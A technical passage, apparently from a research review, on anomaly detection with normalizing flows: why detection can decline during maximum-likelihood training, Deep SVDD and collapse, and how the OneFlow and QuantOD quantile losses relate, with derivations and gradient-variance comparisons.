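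The objectives are mismatched because training rewards a good description of the normal data, while detection also depends on where the anomalies are. Duarte and colleagues point out that even a perfect density estimate doesn't guarantee good detection. In *OOD Detection with immature Models*, Montazeran and Köthe (2025) explain this by the overlap between normal data and outliers. The best possible ranking uses the ratio of the normal density to the outlier density, so a model closer to that ratio can detect outliers better than the true normal density does.

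One study trained Glow on CIFAR-10 pixels and used traffic signs as the outliers. With likelihood as the score, the AUROC was 0.631 after 50 epochs and 0.550 after full training. Most of the study's other results use a gradient-based score, and the effect of longer training varies among them. For a model trained on ImageNet and tested on single images, with SVHN as the outliers, AUROC rose from 0.895 at epoch 40 to 0.999 at the end of training. The epoch used to represent partial training also differs from row to row of the results. If the researchers chose these epochs by detection performance, the results overstate how well partly trained models detect outliers.

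Held-out likelihood and detection performance can diverge even when the anomalies are not unusual. The average likelihood can rise because the fit improves near the centre of the data, even as it gets worse near the 95% boundary, and a plot of the average would not show this. This is the case QuantOD's explanation describes, and a quantile loss is the natural remedy for it.

### Hidden anomalies in the training data

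Outliers hidden in the training data cause another kind of decline. *ODIM* (2023) reports that likelihood-based models fit inliers first and memorise the outliers later, so an under-trained model separates the two best. In *GradStop* (2024), Zhang, Zheng and colleagues trained an autoencoder (a network that learns to reconstruct its input) on the Shuttle dataset. Detection fluctuated or declined while the loss kept improving, but the decline disappeared when they removed the outliers from the training data.

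This looks like overfitting, but a held-out set from the same contaminated source would contain similar anomalies, so learning them could also improve held-out likelihood. Early stopping on that likelihood might therefore come too late.

Kim and Kim (2026), in *What Drives the Inlier-Memorization Effect?*, proved that the early advantage exists for a simple autoencoder with a fixed decoder. Under their assumptions, every inlier has a smaller error than any well-separated outlier during a window of training steps. The window is longer when outliers are few and the inlier clusters are compact and similar in size. A small cluster of normal data shortens the window, because the model may treat the cluster as anomalous. They say the effect also occurs in normalizing flows, but their proof doesn't cover flows.

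Two stopping rules use this pattern without needing labels. *EntropyStop* (2024) halts training when the entropy of the samples' losses stops falling. *GradStop* compares the gradients of the samples that influence the model most with those of the samples that influence it least. Both are designed for contaminated training data. Contamination is unlikely to explain the declines on CIFAR-10, a curated dataset in which hidden anomalies should be rare, so these rules are unlikely to fix them.

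### Would early stopping be enough?

Early stopping on validation loss would rescue the mean loss only if detection peaked where that loss was lowest. In the experiment by Cook and colleagues, it peaked far earlier. Cui, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Quantitative Benchmarking of Anomaly Detection Methods in Digital Pathology*, tested stopping rules on 23 detectors, three of them flows. These are the average AUROCs of the flows on real pathology images:

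| Flow | Last of 200 epochs | Epoch with lowest loss | Epoch chosen with labelled anomalies |
|---|---|---|---|
| CS-Flow | 0.460 | 0.590 | 0.597 |
| FastFlow | 0.729 | 0.701 | 0.760 |
| CFLOW-AD | 0.724 | 0.729 | 0.752 |

Stopping at the lowest loss helped CS-Flow a great deal, hurt FastFlow slightly and made almost no difference to CFLOW-AD. Over all 23 detectors, it raised the average from 0.626 to 0.632, while using labelled anomalies to choose the epoch raised it to 0.679. The text describes the loss as the one on normal validation images, but a caption describes it as the training loss. If it was the training loss, the results are weaker evidence about conventional early stopping.

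Stopping training early can also be a mistake. In *How to pick the best anomaly detector?* (2025), the validation loss of a classifier-based detector for particle physics showed no visible correlation with detection performance. In one run, the detector found the signal only after about 30 epochs, when the validation loss already indicated considerable overfitting. The loss averages over all events, most of which are background. *Towards a Certificate of Trust* (2025) found that the likelihood from a diffusion model became a better guide to prediction errors over 500 epochs of training. The validation loss was a useful guide there, since it levelled off together with the likelihood.

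A simpler rule is to train for a fixed, very short time. Cook and colleagues used a single epoch for all their main results. On 512-dimensional features from a ResNet18 classifier, their flow separated CIFAR-10 from SVHN with an AUROC of 96.1%. QuantOD's quantile loss reached 94.9% on the same pair of datasets, with the same type and size of features. This comparison can't show which loss is better, because the classifiers were different and Cook and colleagues scaled every feature vector to unit length. Without that scaling, their AUROC was only 85.6%. But the comparison does make the final epoch of a long run a weak baseline for the mean loss. Cook and colleagues also found that the best number of epochs depends on the outliers, the flow and the classifier, so one epoch won't always be best.

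Regularisation is another possible remedy. In *Improving Normalizing Flows with the Approximate Mass for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Chali, Kucher and colleagues trained RealNVP on CIFAR-10 and scored images by how steeply the log-likelihood changes around them. At epoch 60 this score was higher for SVHN than for CIFAR-10, as intended, but by epoch 100 the order had reversed. They attribute the reversal to "silent overfitting", in which the density becomes too steep around individual training images without visible signs in the likelihood. Adding the steepness to the loss as a penalty raised the AUROC of the fully trained model from 0.0008 to 0.969. The penalty requires a second backward pass for every batch, and the result doesn't show that it would fix a detector that uses the density itself.

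### What a fair test needs

A fair test would train the same flow on the same features with both losses, using several random seeds. After every epoch, it would record the mean and 5% quantile of the log-likelihood on held-out normal data, and FPR95 on several outlier datasets. The quantile run would have to continue long enough to show whether it also declines. The test would put the same effort into tuning dropout and weight decay for each loss, and would choose each stopping rule without using the test outliers. For example, training with the mean loss could stop at the best held-out mean, and training with the quantile loss at the best held-out quantile.

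The curves could then help to separate the possible causes of a decline:

| Held-out mean log-likelihood | Held-out 5% quantile | Likely cause of worse detection | What to try |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls | Usually falls | Overfitting | Early stopping, regularisation, more data |
| Rises | Falls | Better fit at the centre, worse fit near the boundary | A quantile loss |
| Rises | Rises | Anomalies in places where the model's density is growing | Different features or a different score |

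In Cook and colleagues' experiment, the held-out mean was still improving when detection began to decline, which rules out ordinary overfitting as the initial cause. They didn't report the 5% quantile, so we can't tell from their results whether a quantile loss would have prevented the decline.

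## How can a flow be trained for one quantile instead of the whole density?

OneFlow and QuantOD both replace the average over all samples with a loss that depends on a single quantile. OneFlow takes a quantile of distances in latent space and minimises a volume, while QuantOD takes a quantile of log densities and maximises it. The two losses are nearly the same. Both methods derive from older ones that draw a boundary around the data without estimating a density.

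### From support vectors to Deep SVDD

Schölkopf et al. (2001), in *Estimating the Support of a High-Dimensional Distribution*, introduced the one-class support vector machine. A kernel maps each input x to a point Φ(x) in a feature space, and the method looks for a hyperplane that separates the mapped data from the origin with a wide margin. It minimises

$$\tfrac12\lVert v\rVert^2-\rho+\frac{1}{\nu n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max\bigl(0,\ \rho-\langle v,\Phi(x_i)\rangle\bigr)$$

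over the direction v and the offset ρ, and flags inputs whose projection ⟨v, Φ(x)⟩ is below ρ. Besides capping the share of training points outside the boundary, the parameter ν sets a lower limit on the share that lie on it or outside it. It acts as a quantile level. With v held fixed, raising ρ slightly reduces the second term by the same amount, but adds 1/(νn) of that amount for every point below ρ. The two effects balance when a share ν of the points lies below, so the best ρ is the ν-quantile of the projections.

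Tax and Duin (2004), in *Support Vector Data Description*, used a sphere instead of a hyperplane. Their method, SVDD, chooses a centre a and a radius R to minimise

$$R^2+\frac{1}{\nu n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max\bigl(0,\ d_i-R^2\bigr),\qquad d_i=\lVert\Phi(x_i)-a\rVert^2.$$

By the same argument, the best R² is the (1 − ν)-quantile of the squared distances. At that R², the loss equals the average of the largest ν share of the squared distances. For example, if ten points have squared distances 1, 2, ..., 10 and ν = 20%, the best R² is 8 and the loss is 8 + (1 + 2)/2 = 9.5, the average of 9 and 10. If the largest squared distance rises from 10 to 100, the best R² is still 8 but the loss rises to 54.5. In finance, this tail average is called conditional value-at-risk. Braun, Jordan and Bach (2026), in *Super-Level-Set Regression*, reject it for their own minimum-volume method because it minimises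 the expected loss in the tail rather than a function of the quantile itself.

Deep SVDD replaces the kernel with a neural network that learns its features together with the sphere. Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues proposed two versions in *Deep One-Class Classification* (2018). The soft-boundary version keeps the SVDD loss, the simpler one-class version minimises the mean squared distance of all samples to the centre, and both add a small penalty on the network's weights. Either version has a trivial solution in which the network maps every input to the centre, the radius shrinks to zero and every input gets the same score. Ruff and colleagues proved that this collapse is possible if the centre is trainable or any hidden layer has a bias term. Bounded activation functions are also unsafe, because a saturated unit acts like a bias. To prevent collapse, they fix the centre at the mean of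 the network's initial outputs, remove all bias terms and use unbounded activations. *Interpretable Maximum Margin Deep Anomaly Detection* (2026) still lists collapse as the first weakness of Deep SVDD.

The simpler version also performed better. Its AUROC, averaged over ten classes, was 94.8% on MNIST and 64.8% on CIFAR-10, compared with 93.5% and 63.3% for the soft boundary, even though the soft-boundary figures use the better of two values of ν. Ruff and colleagues suggest that this may be because their training data contained no anomalies. The result is an early hint that a loss focused on the boundary doesn't necessarily outperform one averaged over all the training data.

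### Why a flow does not collapse

The loss has to account for the flow's change of volume, because invertibility alone doesn't prevent collapse. An invertible flow cannot send two different inputs to the same point, but it can divide every output by a million, which shrinks the radius of any sphere around the latent points by the same factor.

Let w be the factor by which the inverse of the flow scales volume, so w = 1/|det ∂f/∂x|. In a constant-determinant flow, w is the same everywhere, and a latent ball of radius R corresponds to an input region whose volume is proportional to wR^D, where D is the dimension. Dividing f by 10 divides R by 10 and multiplies w by 10^D. The product wR^D stays the same, so shrinking the flow's outputs doesn't reduce the volume of the input region.

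In *Flow-based SVDD for anomaly detection*, Sendera, Śmieja and colleagues (2021) applied this idea to the penalised sphere. FlowSVDD rescales the outputs of a constant-determinant flow so that the whole map preserves volume, and minimises the ordinary SVDD loss. It doesn't need Deep SVDD's restrictions on biases and activations.

Maximum likelihood has the same protection. Abu Zaid, Katzke and colleagues (2025), in *On Uniformly Scaling Flows*, proved that for a constant-determinant flow with a Gaussian base of variance ½ centred at c, the negative log-likelihood is, up to a constant,

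$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lVert f(x_i)-c\rVert^2-\log\left|\det\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right|.$$

The first term is the one-class Deep SVDD loss. The second is the determinant's penalty on contraction, which replaces the penalty on the weights.

The determinant also prevents the rarest inputs from getting the most normal scores, which can happen in Deep SVDD even without collapse to a single point. Abu Zaid and colleagues constructed a map for Gaussian data in more than two dimensions that puts an input x at a distance 1/(a‖x‖) from the centre of the sphere. As a grows, the Deep SVDD loss approaches zero, but the rarest inputs end up nearest the centre. In a constant-determinant flow with a Gaussian base, inputs farther from the latent centre always have lower density under the model.

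Flows can also degenerate in another way. Suppose one pixel is black, with value 0, in every training image. A flow that multiplies this pixel by 1,000 leaves all the latent radii unchanged but divides w by 1,000, so the log volume falls by 6.9. The scaling factor can keep growing, which makes the accepted region ever thinner in that direction. Likelihood training has the same problem. Adding a little noise to the data limits the scaling. Abu Zaid and colleagues describe exploding determinants as a general problem in training flows and counter it with a prior that discourages determinants far from 1.

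### OneFlow: minimise the volume directly

OneFlow looks for the smallest region that holds a share 1 − α of the data, among the regions that a flow maps into a ball around the latent origin. With a constant-determinant flow, one training step goes as follows:

1. Map the n inputs of a batch to latent points f(x₁), ..., f(xₙ).
2. Compute their distances from the origin, rᵢ = ‖f(xᵢ)‖.
3. Estimate the radius R of the ball that holds a share 1 − α of them. OneFlow uses the Bernstein estimator, a smoothed quantile that draws on several radii near the boundary.
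4. Compute the log volume of the corresponding input region,

$$\text{cost}=\log v_D+\log w+D\log R,$$

where v_D is the volume of the unit ball in D dimensions.

5. Change the weights of the flow in the direction that reduces this cost.

The formula in step 4 is a change of variables. The volume of the input region is the integral of the inverse's volume factor over the latent ball. When that factor is constant, the integral is the factor times the ball's volume, v_D R^D. For example, if the data have two features and f(x) = x/10, the inverse's volume factor is w = 100. With R = 2.4, the region has an area of π × 100 × 2.4² ≈ 1,810, which is the area of a disc of radius 24. The logarithm prevents numerical overflow. For an MNIST image, which has 784 pixels, R^D exceeds the largest 64-bit floating-point number once R is above about 2.5.

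OneFlow's loss uses only the radius that encloses most of the latent points, so it doesn't push them toward a Gaussian or any other particular distribution. After training, a point's distance from the center in latent space serves as its anomaly score.

In the earlier example, where 98% of the data follow N(0, 1) and 2% follow N(10, 1), the method finds the shortest interval that holds 95% of the data. Let the flow be f(x) = (x − μ)/σ. Then w = σ, and the loss is the logarithm of the width of the interval around μ that holds 95% of the data. The scale σ cancels, and the minimum is at μ = 0, where the interval runs from −2.16 to 2.16. The Gaussian fitted by maximum likelihood gave a slightly longer interval.

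In a general flow such as RealNVP, w depends on the latent point z, and the integral has no simple formula. Maziarka and colleagues approximate it with m random points e₁, ..., e_m, drawn uniformly from the unit ball:

$$\text{volume}=\int_{\lVert z\rVert\le R}w(z)\,dz\approx v_D R^D\cdot\frac1m\sum_{k=1}^{m}w(R\,e_k).$$

They concede that the accuracy of this estimate is hard to control. In an affine flow, log w is a sum over many coordinates, so w can vary by orders of magnitude. A few rare points can then account for most of the region's volume, and a sample that misses them underestimates it. In high dimensions, nearly all of a ball's volume also lies next to its surface. In 784 dimensions, half of it lies in the outermost 0.09% of the radius, so the random points provide little information about w further inside.

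### Which regions can a constant-determinant flow produce?

A constant determinant limits the densities that a flow can represent, but it restricts the shape of a single region much less. Braun and colleagues prove that a volume-preserving map can turn any bounded region into an ellipsoid if the region has a smooth boundary and is a deformed ball, in one piece and without holes. A linear step then turns the ellipsoid into a ball. In principle, OneFlow therefore loses nothing by using a constant-determinant flow for one value of α when the normal data occupy such a region. A real network with a few coupling layers only approximates these maps.

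Data in several separate clusters are harder to handle. An invertible continuous map cannot join two pieces into one ball, so the accepted region must contain a bridge between the clusters. The bridge can be very thin, but only with extreme distortion. Braun and colleagues avoid the problem by giving each of several components its own flow and taking the union of the resulting regions. In a synthetic test with three clusters and four components, the union adapted to the clusters and held the intended 90% of the data.

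The restriction can also help a flow trained by maximum likelihood. Abu Zaid and colleagues replaced affine with additive coupling in three industrial defect detectors and added linear layers to restore some flexibility. On images from the MVTec AD benchmark, average AUROC rose from 72.5% to 90.8% for CFlow and from 92.7% to 94.5% for U-Flow, but fell from 91.3% to 91.0% for FastFlow. They didn't tune the models for each product, and the original CFlow was very unstable between runs, so much of CFlow's gain probably came from greater stability.

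### QuantOD: raise the density at the boundary

QuantOD works on the features of an image classifier. The first stage trains the classifier in the usual way and then freezes it. The second stage fits a flow to the output of the classifier's penultimate layer, which has 128 numbers per image in the main experiments. For each batch of feature vectors r₁, ..., rₙ, the loss is

$$L_q=-Q_q\bigl(\log p_\theta(r_1),\dots,\log p_\theta(r_n)\bigr),$$

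where Q_q sorts the log densities in ascending order and returns the q-quantile, interpolating between two neighbours if necessary. With the standard setting q = 0.05, minimising the loss raises the log density of a sample that ranks about one-twentieth of the way up from the bottom. After training, *Quantile-Based Maximum Likelihood Training for Outlier Detection* sets the threshold so that the detector accepts 95% of held-out normal data.

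An update that raises the mean log density can make this loss worse. For example, if an update raises the log density of 90% of the samples by 2 and lowers that of the bottom 10% by 1, the mean rises by 1.7 but the 5% quantile falls by 1.

QuantOD freezes the classifier because a trainable one could lower the loss by giving every image the same features, and the flow could then raise the density at that one point without limit. The restrictions in Deep SVDD serve the same purpose. QuantOD doesn't need random points to estimate a volume, so it works with any flow that provides an exact density. Its main results use Glow.

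### A derivation that links the losses

Neither of the two papers compares these losses, but a short derivation shows that they coincide for a constant-determinant flow. Take such a flow f with volume factor w, and divide its output by an adjustable scale s. (NICE can do this through its last layer.) With a standard Gaussian base,

$$-\log p(x)=\frac{D}{2}\log 2\pi+\frac{\lVert f(x)\rVert^2}{2s^2}+D\log s+\log w.$$

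Maximum likelihood averages the log density over the samples, which replaces ‖f(x)‖² with its mean, the square of the root-mean-square radius. QuantOD instead takes the 5% quantile of the log densities. Because the log density falls as the radius ‖f(x)‖ grows, this corresponds to the 95% quantile of the radii, so QuantOD replaces ‖f(x)‖² with the square of that quantile.

Both losses therefore have the same form, with a different radius ρ in the place of ‖f(x)‖. Setting the derivative with respect to s to zero gives s = ρ/√D. Substituting this scale leaves

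$$\log w+D\log\rho+\frac{D}{2}\log\frac{2\pi e}{D}.$$

The last term is a constant. Maximum likelihood thus minimises log w + D log ρ with ρ equal to the root-mean-square radius. QuantOD minimises the same expression with ρ equal to the quantile radius R, and this is OneFlow's cost with α = q, apart from a constant. ∎

In practice, OneFlow smooths the quantile over several samples, while QuantOD interpolates between two. QuantOD also has to learn one scale s for all batches, whereas the scale cancels out of OneFlow's loss in every batch.

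The derivation also reveals what maximum likelihood does at each coverage level. Let V_β be the volume of the input region whose latent ball holds a share β of the data. The mean squared radius is the average of the squared quantile radii over all levels β from 0 to 1, so maximum likelihood on a constant-determinant flow is equivalent to minimising

$$\int_0^1 V_\beta^{2/D}\,d\beta.$$

It tries to make the regions for all coverage levels small at once. FlowSVDD averages the same quantity over only the levels from 1 − ν to 1, and OneFlow minimises it at the single level 1 − α. The Gaussian example, with the flow (x − μ)/σ, shows how much this choice can matter:

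| Objective | Levels that count | Centre μ | Interval holding 95% of the data | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 0 to 100% | 0.20 | −2.00 to 2.40 | 4.41 |
| FlowSVDD, ν = 5% | 95% to 100% | 2.64 | −1.87 to 7.14 | 9.01 |
| OneFlow or QuantOD, α = 5% | 95% | 0.00 | −2.16 to 2.16 | 4.32 |

The penalised sphere does far worse than maximum likelihood here because FlowSVDD gives a large weight to levels above 98%, whose regions have to reach the stray cluster at 10. Raising ν to 40% and then calibrating the cut-off for 95%, as Thomas and colleagues recommend for the kernel method, brings the centre back to 0.23. The quantile objective leaves out all levels above 95%, so the stray cluster does not affect it.

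If one flow can make all the regions as small as possible at once, it is optimal for every objective. This happens, for instance, when the data follow a Gaussian distribution deformed by a volume-preserving map. The choice of levels matters when shrinking the region for one level enlarges the region for another.

Braun and colleagues train in two phases, moving from one end of this range to the other. Their regions depend on additional input variables, but the principle is the same. The first phase minimises the average volume over all coverage levels. The second uses only samples whose scores fall in a band around the target quantile, and the band narrows during training. In a synthetic test with exponential noise and a target of 30%, the first phase pushed the centre of the interval towards the median, and the second phase corrected it. For an exponential distribution with mean 1, the median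 is 0.69, which lies outside the shortest interval containing 30% of the data, from 0 to 0.36.

On six real datasets, their method was competitive with a conditional density estimator in the trade-off between the region's volume and its coverage, but not clearly better. The two methods used different model families, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the loss, though it suggests that a good density estimate leaves limited room for improvement.

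### A bound on the volume for any flow

The equivalence above needs a constant determinant, and QuantOD's main results come from Glow, which doesn't have one. A weaker relation holds for every density model, again by a short derivation. Let t be the q-quantile of the model's density over the normal data, and let A be the region where the density is at least t. The region A holds at least a share 1 − q of the data. Since a density integrates to 1 and is at least t everywhere in A,

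$$1\ \ge\ \int_A p_\theta(x)\,dx\ \ge\ t\cdot\mathrm{vol}(A).$$

Hence vol(A) ≤ 1/t. QuantOD's loss is −log t, so

$$\log\mathrm{vol}(A)\le L_q.$$

Minimising the loss therefore lowers an upper bound on the log volume of the accepted region. Unlike OneFlow's approximation for general flows, the bound needs no random points. It is exact for the population of normal data, and a batch provides an estimate of t.

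The derivation in the previous section gives the exact gap in the bound for a constant-determinant flow with the best scale. The gap is close to ½ log(πD), which is about 3.0 in 128 dimensions, so 1/t overstates the volume by a factor of 20. In 128 dimensions, a ball with 20 times the volume has a radius only 2.4% larger. The gap is also the same for every constant-determinant flow, so it doesn't affect which region training selects.

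In a general flow the gap can change. A flow can reduce the loss by shrinking the accepted region, or by making the density inside it flatter while the region stays the same. A lower loss is then no proof of a smaller region. A standard Gaussian in one dimension illustrates this. Its smallest region with 95% of the data is the interval from −1.96 to 1.96, which is 3.92 wide. All three models below accept exactly this interval:

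| Model | Density at the boundary, t | Bound on the width, 1/t | QuantOD's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The true density, N(0, 1) | 0.058 | 17.1 | 2.84 |
| A Gaussian with standard deviation 1.96 | 0.123 | 8.1 | 2.09 |
| Uniform density on the interval | 0.255 | 3.92 | 1.37 |

The true density has the highest loss of the three. If the model can only be a Gaussian, training gives it a standard deviation of 1.96, nearly twice the correct value. If the model can take any form, the uniform density has the lowest loss.

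This holds in general. Let V* be the volume of the smallest region with at least a share 1 − q of the data. For any model, the region A has at least this volume, so t ≤ 1/vol(A) ≤ 1/V*, and the loss cannot be lower than log V*. A model reaches this minimum only if A is a minimum-volume set and the density has the constant value t inside it, with no probability left for anywhere else. The optimum is a uniform density on the minimum-volume set. ∎

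QuantOD's name for its objective, "quantile-based maximum likelihood", is somewhat misleading, because even with unlimited data and flexibility, the quantile loss leads to a density that has the right boundary but differs from the true one. A real flow with a Gaussian base never fully reaches that density, because its own density is positive everywhere and training stops early. A constant-determinant flow cannot flatten its density at all, because it always keeps the profile of the Gaussian base.

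### What happens at other thresholds?

At the theoretical optimum, a quantile-trained density model gives only two scores, one inside the boundary and one outside, so it can't rank two accepted inputs or two flagged ones. If its false alarm rate is α and its miss rate is m, its AUROC is 1 − (α + m)/2, counting ties as half. With α = 5% and m = 10%, this is 0.925. A score with the same boundary could have a higher AUROC if it also ranked inputs well on each side.

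Real flows give different scores to different inputs, but little in the loss makes the order correct away from the trained boundary. In OneFlow, a volume-preserving change that moves a dense cluster from the centre of the ball towards its edge does not change the loss, as long as the cluster stays inside. The order of the latent distances within the ball therefore depends on the architecture, the starting weights and how training proceeds. Smoothness in the flow helps, because a ball slightly larger or smaller than the trained one usually corresponds to a similar region of input space.

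An asymmetric distribution shows what a change of threshold can cost. Suppose the normal data follow an exponential distribution with mean 1, and the detector accepts an interval around a centre μ. OneFlow with α = 5% puts the centre at 1.50, and a Gaussian fitted by maximum likelihood puts it at the mean, 1. These are the widths of the intervals after calibration for three coverage levels:

| Share of data accepted | Shortest interval | Trained for 95% | Maximum likelihood |
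|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 | 1.92 | 1.27 |
| 95% | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.99 |
| 99% | 4.61 | 6.21 | 7.21 |

The quantile objective is exactly right at 95%, the level it was trained for. Moving its threshold to accept 99% makes the interval 35% wider than necessary, but still narrower than the maximum-likelihood interval. At 50%, it does worse than maximum likelihood. The benefit extends to nearby levels in this example, but nothing guarantees that it will in others.

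A user who needs another false alarm rate can retrain the model with a new α, but regions trained for different levels need not be nested, a problem that Thomas and colleagues describe for the one-class support vector machine. An input can lie inside the region trained for 95% and outside the one trained for 99%, so the detector meant to be more permissive flags an input that the stricter one accepts. This cannot happen when the user instead moves the threshold on a single score.

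## Which training samples drive each objective, and what follows from that?

Each training step makes a small change to the network's weights in the direction that reduces the loss on the current batch. The gradient of the loss gives this direction, and we can split it into contributions from individual samples. Every sample contributes under maximum likelihood, but only a few samples near the boundary contribute under a quantile objective. This difference affects how noisy training is, how large the batches must be and what happens to unusual samples in the training data.

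### Every sample counts under maximum likelihood

For a constant-determinant flow, maximum likelihood and the quantile objectives all minimise log w + D log ρ. The volume factor w is the same for every input, so the data enter only through ρ, which depends on the latent radii rᵢ = ‖f(xᵢ)‖. Under maximum likelihood, ρ is the root-mean-square radius, and differentiating gives

$$\nabla(D\log\rho)=D\sum_{i=1}^{n}\omega_i\,\nabla\log r_i,\qquad \omega_i=\frac{r_i^2}{\sum_{j} r_j^2}.$$

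Every sample has some weight ωᵢ, proportional to its squared distance from the latent origin, so a sample twice as far away counts four times as much.

In the example with 98% of the data at 0 and 2% at 10, the small cluster has 66% of the weight at the Gaussian's maximum-likelihood fit. If the cluster is at 50 instead, it has 96%.

The imbalance is much milder in high dimensions if the latent points follow a Gaussian, because nearly all of them lie at almost the same distance from the origin. In a standard Gaussian, the farthest 5% of points hold 28% of the weight in one dimension but only about 6% in 128 dimensions.

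These figures bear on the suggestion in *Quantile-Based Maximum Likelihood Training for Outlier Detection* that the mean loss favours samples near the centre over those at the boundary. Sample for sample, the formula implies the opposite for a constant-determinant flow, since a boundary sample has the larger weight. The suggestion is more convincing for the boundary samples as a group. QuantOD's features have 128 dimensions, and if the farthest 5% hold only 6% of the weight, an update that helps the other 95% can reduce the mean loss even if it harms the boundary. (QuantOD's main results use Glow, where the determinant varies between inputs, so the radius alone doesn't fix a sample's weight.)

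### One sample, two samples or forty

The simplest quantile estimate uses one sample from the sorted batch. With 256 samples and α = 5%, the estimate is the 13th-largest radius. All the weight falls on that sample, and the other 255 affect the update only by determining which one ranks 13th. This is the extreme case of gradient sparsity, the property that only a few samples in each batch affect the update.

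QuantOD interpolates between two neighbours. Under the usual convention, which is the default in NumPy, the q-quantile of n sorted values sits at position 1 + (n − 1)q. For a batch of 128 and q = 0.05, the position is 7.35, so the loss is

$$L_q=-\bigl(0.65\,\ell_{(7)}+0.35\,\ell_{(8)}\bigr),$$

where ℓ₍₇₎ and ℓ₍₈₎ are the seventh- and eighth-lowest log densities in the batch. The other 126 samples get no gradient. One epoch on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images has about 390 batches, so at most about 780 images influence the flow per epoch, nearly all of them from the lowest 13% by log density.

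OneFlow spreads the weight more widely. It sorts the radii in descending order, r₍₁₎ ≥ r₍₂₎ ≥ ... ≥ r₍ₙ₎, and computes the Bernstein estimator

$$R_\alpha=\sum_{j=0}^{n-1} b_j\,r_{(j+1)},\qquad b_j=\frac{(n-1)!}{j!\,(n-1-j)!}\,\alpha^{j}(1-\alpha)^{n-1-j}.$$

The weight bⱼ is the probability of exactly j successes in n − 1 trials that each succeed with probability α. For example, with radii 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and α = 20%, the weights are 0.410, 0.410, 0.154, 0.026 and 0.002, and the estimate is 4.2.

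For larger batches, the binomial distribution is close to a Gaussian with mean nα and standard deviation √(nα(1 − α)). Almost all the weight lies within three standard deviations of the mean, so the samples that matter make up a share of about

$$\frac{6\sqrt{n\alpha(1-\alpha)}}{n}=6\sqrt{\frac{\alpha(1-\alpha)}{n}}$$

of the batch. For n = 256 and α = 5%, this is 8.2%, or about 21 samples, which is the figure of 8% that Maziarka and colleagues give. Their experiments used batches of 1,000, for which the same formula gives 4.1%, or about 41 samples.

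With a larger batch, the estimator averages over more samples from a narrower band of coverage levels. The band runs from about 91% to 99% with a batch of 256, and from 93% to 97% with a batch of 1,000.

### Support vectors and conditional value-at-risk

Maziarka and colleagues compare these boundary samples to the support vectors of a one-class support vector machine, the training samples with nonzero weight in its score. The comparison holds for samples well inside the boundary, which have no weight in either method, but fails for samples far outside it. As Thomas and colleagues explain, the support vectors are all the samples on or outside the boundary, with weights of at most 1/(νn). Those strictly outside have exactly this maximum weight, however far away they are, whereas in OneFlow the weight falls almost to zero a little way beyond the boundary.

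Sparsity saves time when a support vector machine scores a new input, because the machine needs only its support vectors. OneFlow does not get this saving because it is sparse only within each update and uses the whole network for scoring.

The support vector machine keeps the outer samples because its loss contains the tail average, or conditional value-at-risk. If Q_β is the β-quantile of the radii, this average at level 1 − α is

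$$\mathrm{CVaR}=\frac1\alpha\int_{1-\alpha}^{1}Q_\beta\,d\beta.$$

OneFlow targets the single value Q at 1 − α, known in finance as value-at-risk. *Novelty detection on path space* (2025) describes training a one-class support vector machine as minimising a conditional value-at-risk plus a penalty on the weights, with the resulting value-at-risk as the cut-off.

OneFlow's target and the tail average can select different models. Suppose two flows have the same volume factor. The first has a 95% radius of 2, and the samples beyond it have an average radius of 12. The second has a 95% radius of 3, and the samples beyond it have an average radius of 4. OneFlow would select the first flow because its accepted region is smaller, while minimising the tail average would select the second.

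A tail average has two advantages. It is convex whenever the loss for each sample is convex, so the kernel methods have no poor local optima. It also uses every sample in the tail, about six in a batch of 128 at α = 5%, compared with QuantOD's two. Even six may be too few. *Superquantile-based learning* (2022) warns that the gradients of a tail average can have high variance, because most of a random batch carries no information about the tail.

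Another option is to keep the tail samples but limit the influence of the most extreme ones. *Breakdown Point of Robust Support Vector Machine* (2014) does this for ordinary classification by truncating the loss, so that a sample's penalty stops growing beyond some point.

### Noisier updates

A quantile estimated from a batch varies from one batch to the next. For a plain sample quantile, the variance is approximately

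$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat R)\approx\frac{\alpha(1-\alpha)}{n\,g(R)^2},$$

where g(R) is the probability density of the radii at the true quantile R. The estimate is worst where samples are sparse, as they are in a tail. For a one-dimensional standard Gaussian, the 95% radius is 1.96 and g(R) is 0.117. The standard deviation of the estimate is then 0.16 for a batch of 128 and 0.06 for a batch of 1,000.

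An error of 0.16 is 8% of the radius, while the root-mean-square radius that maximum likelihood uses has an error of 6% with the same batch. So the quantile is only slightly harder to estimate, although its gradient is far noisier.

*Conformal Risk Minimization with Variance Reduction* (Noorani, Romero and colleagues, 2024) studies conformal training, which trains a classifier to give a short list of labels that contains the right one with a chosen probability. Its loss also depends on a batch quantile. The paper proves that the true gradient of a quantile is an average over all possible samples at the boundary. A plain batch quantile replaces this average with one random boundary sample. A larger batch places that sample more precisely on the boundary, but the gradient still relies on a single sample, so its variance doesn't fall to zero.

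In the example with 98% of the data at 0, the best interval runs from −2.16 to 2.16, so its centre should stay at 0. In any one batch, the boundary sample lies near one end or the other, so the gradient pushes the centre left or right with equal strength and equal probability. This happens even with a batch of a million samples. An update can balance the two ends only by averaging several boundary samples.

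We can compare the losses by asking how many equally weighted samples would give an equally noisy average, if the gradients of individual samples are independent and vary by the same amount:

| Loss, with α = 5% | Batch | Samples with noticeable weight | Equivalent number of equally weighted samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean log density | 128 | 128 | 128 |
| Plain quantile | Any | 1 | 1 |
| QuantOD | 128 | 2 | 1.8 |
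| OneFlow | 256 | About 21 | 12 |
| OneFlow | 1,000 | About 41 | 24 |

On this measure, QuantOD's gradient has about 70 times the variance of the mean loss's gradient for the same batch. The variance of OneFlow's gradient is inversely proportional to the square root of the batch size, so a batch four times as large halves it. The same increase cuts the variance of the mean loss's gradient to a quarter.

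A model can still learn from noisy gradients if its steps are small. In large batches, the gradient of a batch quantile is nearly right on average, so the errors of successive updates largely cancel. QuantOD's learning rate of 0.00009 helps, but training that relies on this cancellation needs many steps. Maziarka and colleagues reject the plain quantile partly because they expect training on one point per batch to be very slow.

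They also object that the plain quantile isn't continuous, which is true as α varies but not as the network's weights change. Noorani and colleagues show that the quantile is differentiable with probability one when the scores have a continuous distribution. Smoothing is useful because it averages over more samples.

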